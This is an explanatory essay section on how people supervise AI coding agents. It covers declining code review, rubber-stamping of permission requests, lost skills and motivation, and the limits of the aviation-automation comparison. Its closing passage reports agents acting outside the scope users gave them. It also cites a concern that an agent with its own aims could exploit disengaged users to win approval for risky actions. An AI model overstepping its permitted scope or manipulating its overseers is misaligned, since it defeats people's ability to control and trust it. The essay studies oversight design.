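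Overload may also explain only part of the decline in human review. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, and some of these may not have needed human review. When people did review AI-written changes, they didn't just approve them without scrutiny. These changes took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author.

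Public projects show a less uniform decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed AI research and development projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had already been lower than other people's in early 2024, at about 50%, before agents were in use.

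*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. Two-thirds edited, checked or discussed review comments that AI had drafted. Using AI this way probably lets reviewers cover more code, but a reviewer who relies on one AI system to explain another's work may miss what both overlook.

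### Approving without reading

The person who runs an agent has to supervise it while it works. Most of the evidence on how people do this comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and produced the figures itself. At the time of Anthropic's first study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user chose automatic approval. Users could also interrupt the agent during a "turn", the period from when it starts work to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

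| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% |

In the figures for automatic approval, new users had fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users had about 750. Anthropic interprets the increases in automatic approval and interruptions as a change in how people supervise. In its view, beginners check each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder more cautiously describes the increase in interruptions as slight.

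If Anthropic is right, the users who approve the fewest actions still have agency, because they watch the work and can redirect it. They would be closer to consultants than to observers in Feng and colleagues' terms. They have also changed the division of work themselves, as operators do in adaptable automation, although the data do not show whether this gave better results than a fixed division.

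Other explanations are possible. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. Users also interrupt for reasons other than preventing a mistake. By Claude's own classification, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Judging how well these people monitored the agent would require knowing how many serious mistakes occurred in the turns that nobody interrupted.

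Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more earlier requests.

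This decline resembles the complacency that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured in 1993. The testers' own code was not at risk, though, and programmers with more to lose might have read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify a change to its product.

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, which is more revealing because a plan gives them a chance to change the direction of the work and a single command seldom does. Some of those rejections may have reflected taste, but the contrast suggests that people use their authority more when each decision matters. It also supports delegating whole plans, as operators do with plays.

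These results are hard to reconcile with the HAT claims about too much and too little control. The testers had a great deal of formal control, since they had the final say on every action, but most of their decisions made no difference to the outcome. The number of approvals an operator gives is therefore a poor measure of operator agency, and requiring more approvals can make the operator less attentive.

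In August 2026 Anthropic replaced action-by-action approval with an automated check as the default for individual users and teams. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to working systems. This leaves people with the rarer and harder cases, as Bainbridge's ironies would predict, and they need enough skill to judge those cases.

### Skill and motivation

Programmers who learn with AI may not acquire the skill needed to supervise it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. They gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant, then tested everyone without it. The AI group averaged 50% on the test, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group also finished the tasks slightly sooner on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

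Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. But participants chose how to use it, so the more curious ones may have asked more questions. Shen and Tamkin also worked on Anthropic's study of autonomy, so the trial is not independent of the industry, although its main result is unfavorable to the product.

The trial measured how well people learned a new skill over a short period, not whether experts lose old skills through disuse. But it is relevant to Bainbridge's worry about the generation that follows the manual operators, because a programmer who never learns how a library works will find it hard to notice when an agent misuses it.

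Similar results from schools suggest that the problem extends beyond programming. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those with access to a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam they took unaided. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them, and they improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. This may have worked because people did the practising themselves, but the two trials also differed in subject, participants and much else.

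People may also lose interest in the work. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 participants in total. Participants did office tasks such as drafting an email, brainstorming or writing a performance review. According to Fortune (2025), some used ChatGPT for the first task and worked alone on the second, while others did both without help.

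AI improved people's performance on the task they used it for, but the improvement did not carry over to the next task. When people went from working with AI to working alone, they felt more in control but less motivated and more bored. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss of motivation to feeling disconnected from the task. A simpler explanation is that writing an email unaided may seem tedious just after AI has made the previous task easy.

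Sheridan lists loss of control and the sense of not being productive together as causes of alienation. In these experiments, the feeling of control returned when the AI was removed, but motivation did not. Giving operators more control may therefore not be enough to keep them interested. But the experiments were short and the participants had no continuing responsibility for the results, so the experiments are weak evidence about people who supervise agents for years.

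*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* shows the trade-off between efficiency and alienation more directly by comparing ways of dividing creative work between people and AI. Several arrangements saved time, but giving people a passive part in the early creative stages could reduce both their satisfaction and the quality of the work. Better writers may have suffered more from being left out. This fits the HAT argument, since the most skilled people have the most to contribute when they share the decisions.

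### Where the comparison with cockpits fails

Programmers can usually take longer to step in than pilots, who may have only seconds. They can leave a suspicious change until the next day, test it before release and reverse it later. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface were irreversible, though the estimate relies on Claude's classification of those actions. A slow takeover, the main danger in the first HAT claim, is therefore less harmful in most software work.

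Extra time helps less if nobody understands the code. When something breaks, a team that approved thousands of lines without reading them will have to work out what the code does, perhaps while customers cannot use the service. Other office work may be harder to check than code. Anthropic points out that people can run code to see whether it works, while verifying an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort.

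Coding agents also differ from aircraft automation in certification. Aviation authorities approve an autopilot for defined functions, and pilots train on the system they will use. F-16 pilots, for example, could learn the single manoeuvre that Auto GCAS performs. A coding agent has no such fixed task, and may write a test and later alter a customer database. Its model and tools can also change. During the period that He and colleagues studied, three major new models came out and the company switched coding tools. What users learned about an agent's mistakes last month may therefore no longer apply.

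Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" to fill part of this gap. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may work with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed. To avoid Boeing's mistake with MCAS, the outside body would also have to test the users, because a certificate that relies on a human approver gives little assurance if approvers refuse only one dangerous command in seven.

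The most serious difference concerns HAT's assumption of a shared goal. The autopilot at Nagoya worked against its crew but was performing a known function. In 2026, AI developers, including Anthropic, reported that agents had acted outside the scope people gave them.

An agent that does this undermines two of NASA's remedies. Transparency helps an operator only if the agent describes its plans accurately, and operator-directed execution works only if the agent waits for the operator's decision. Feng and colleagues also suggest that an agent with its own aims could take advantage of a disengaged user and gradually win approval for risky actions. Designers therefore need safeguards that work without the agent's cooperation, such as restricted access to files and accounts, and supervisors need a way to check what an agent has done without asking it.
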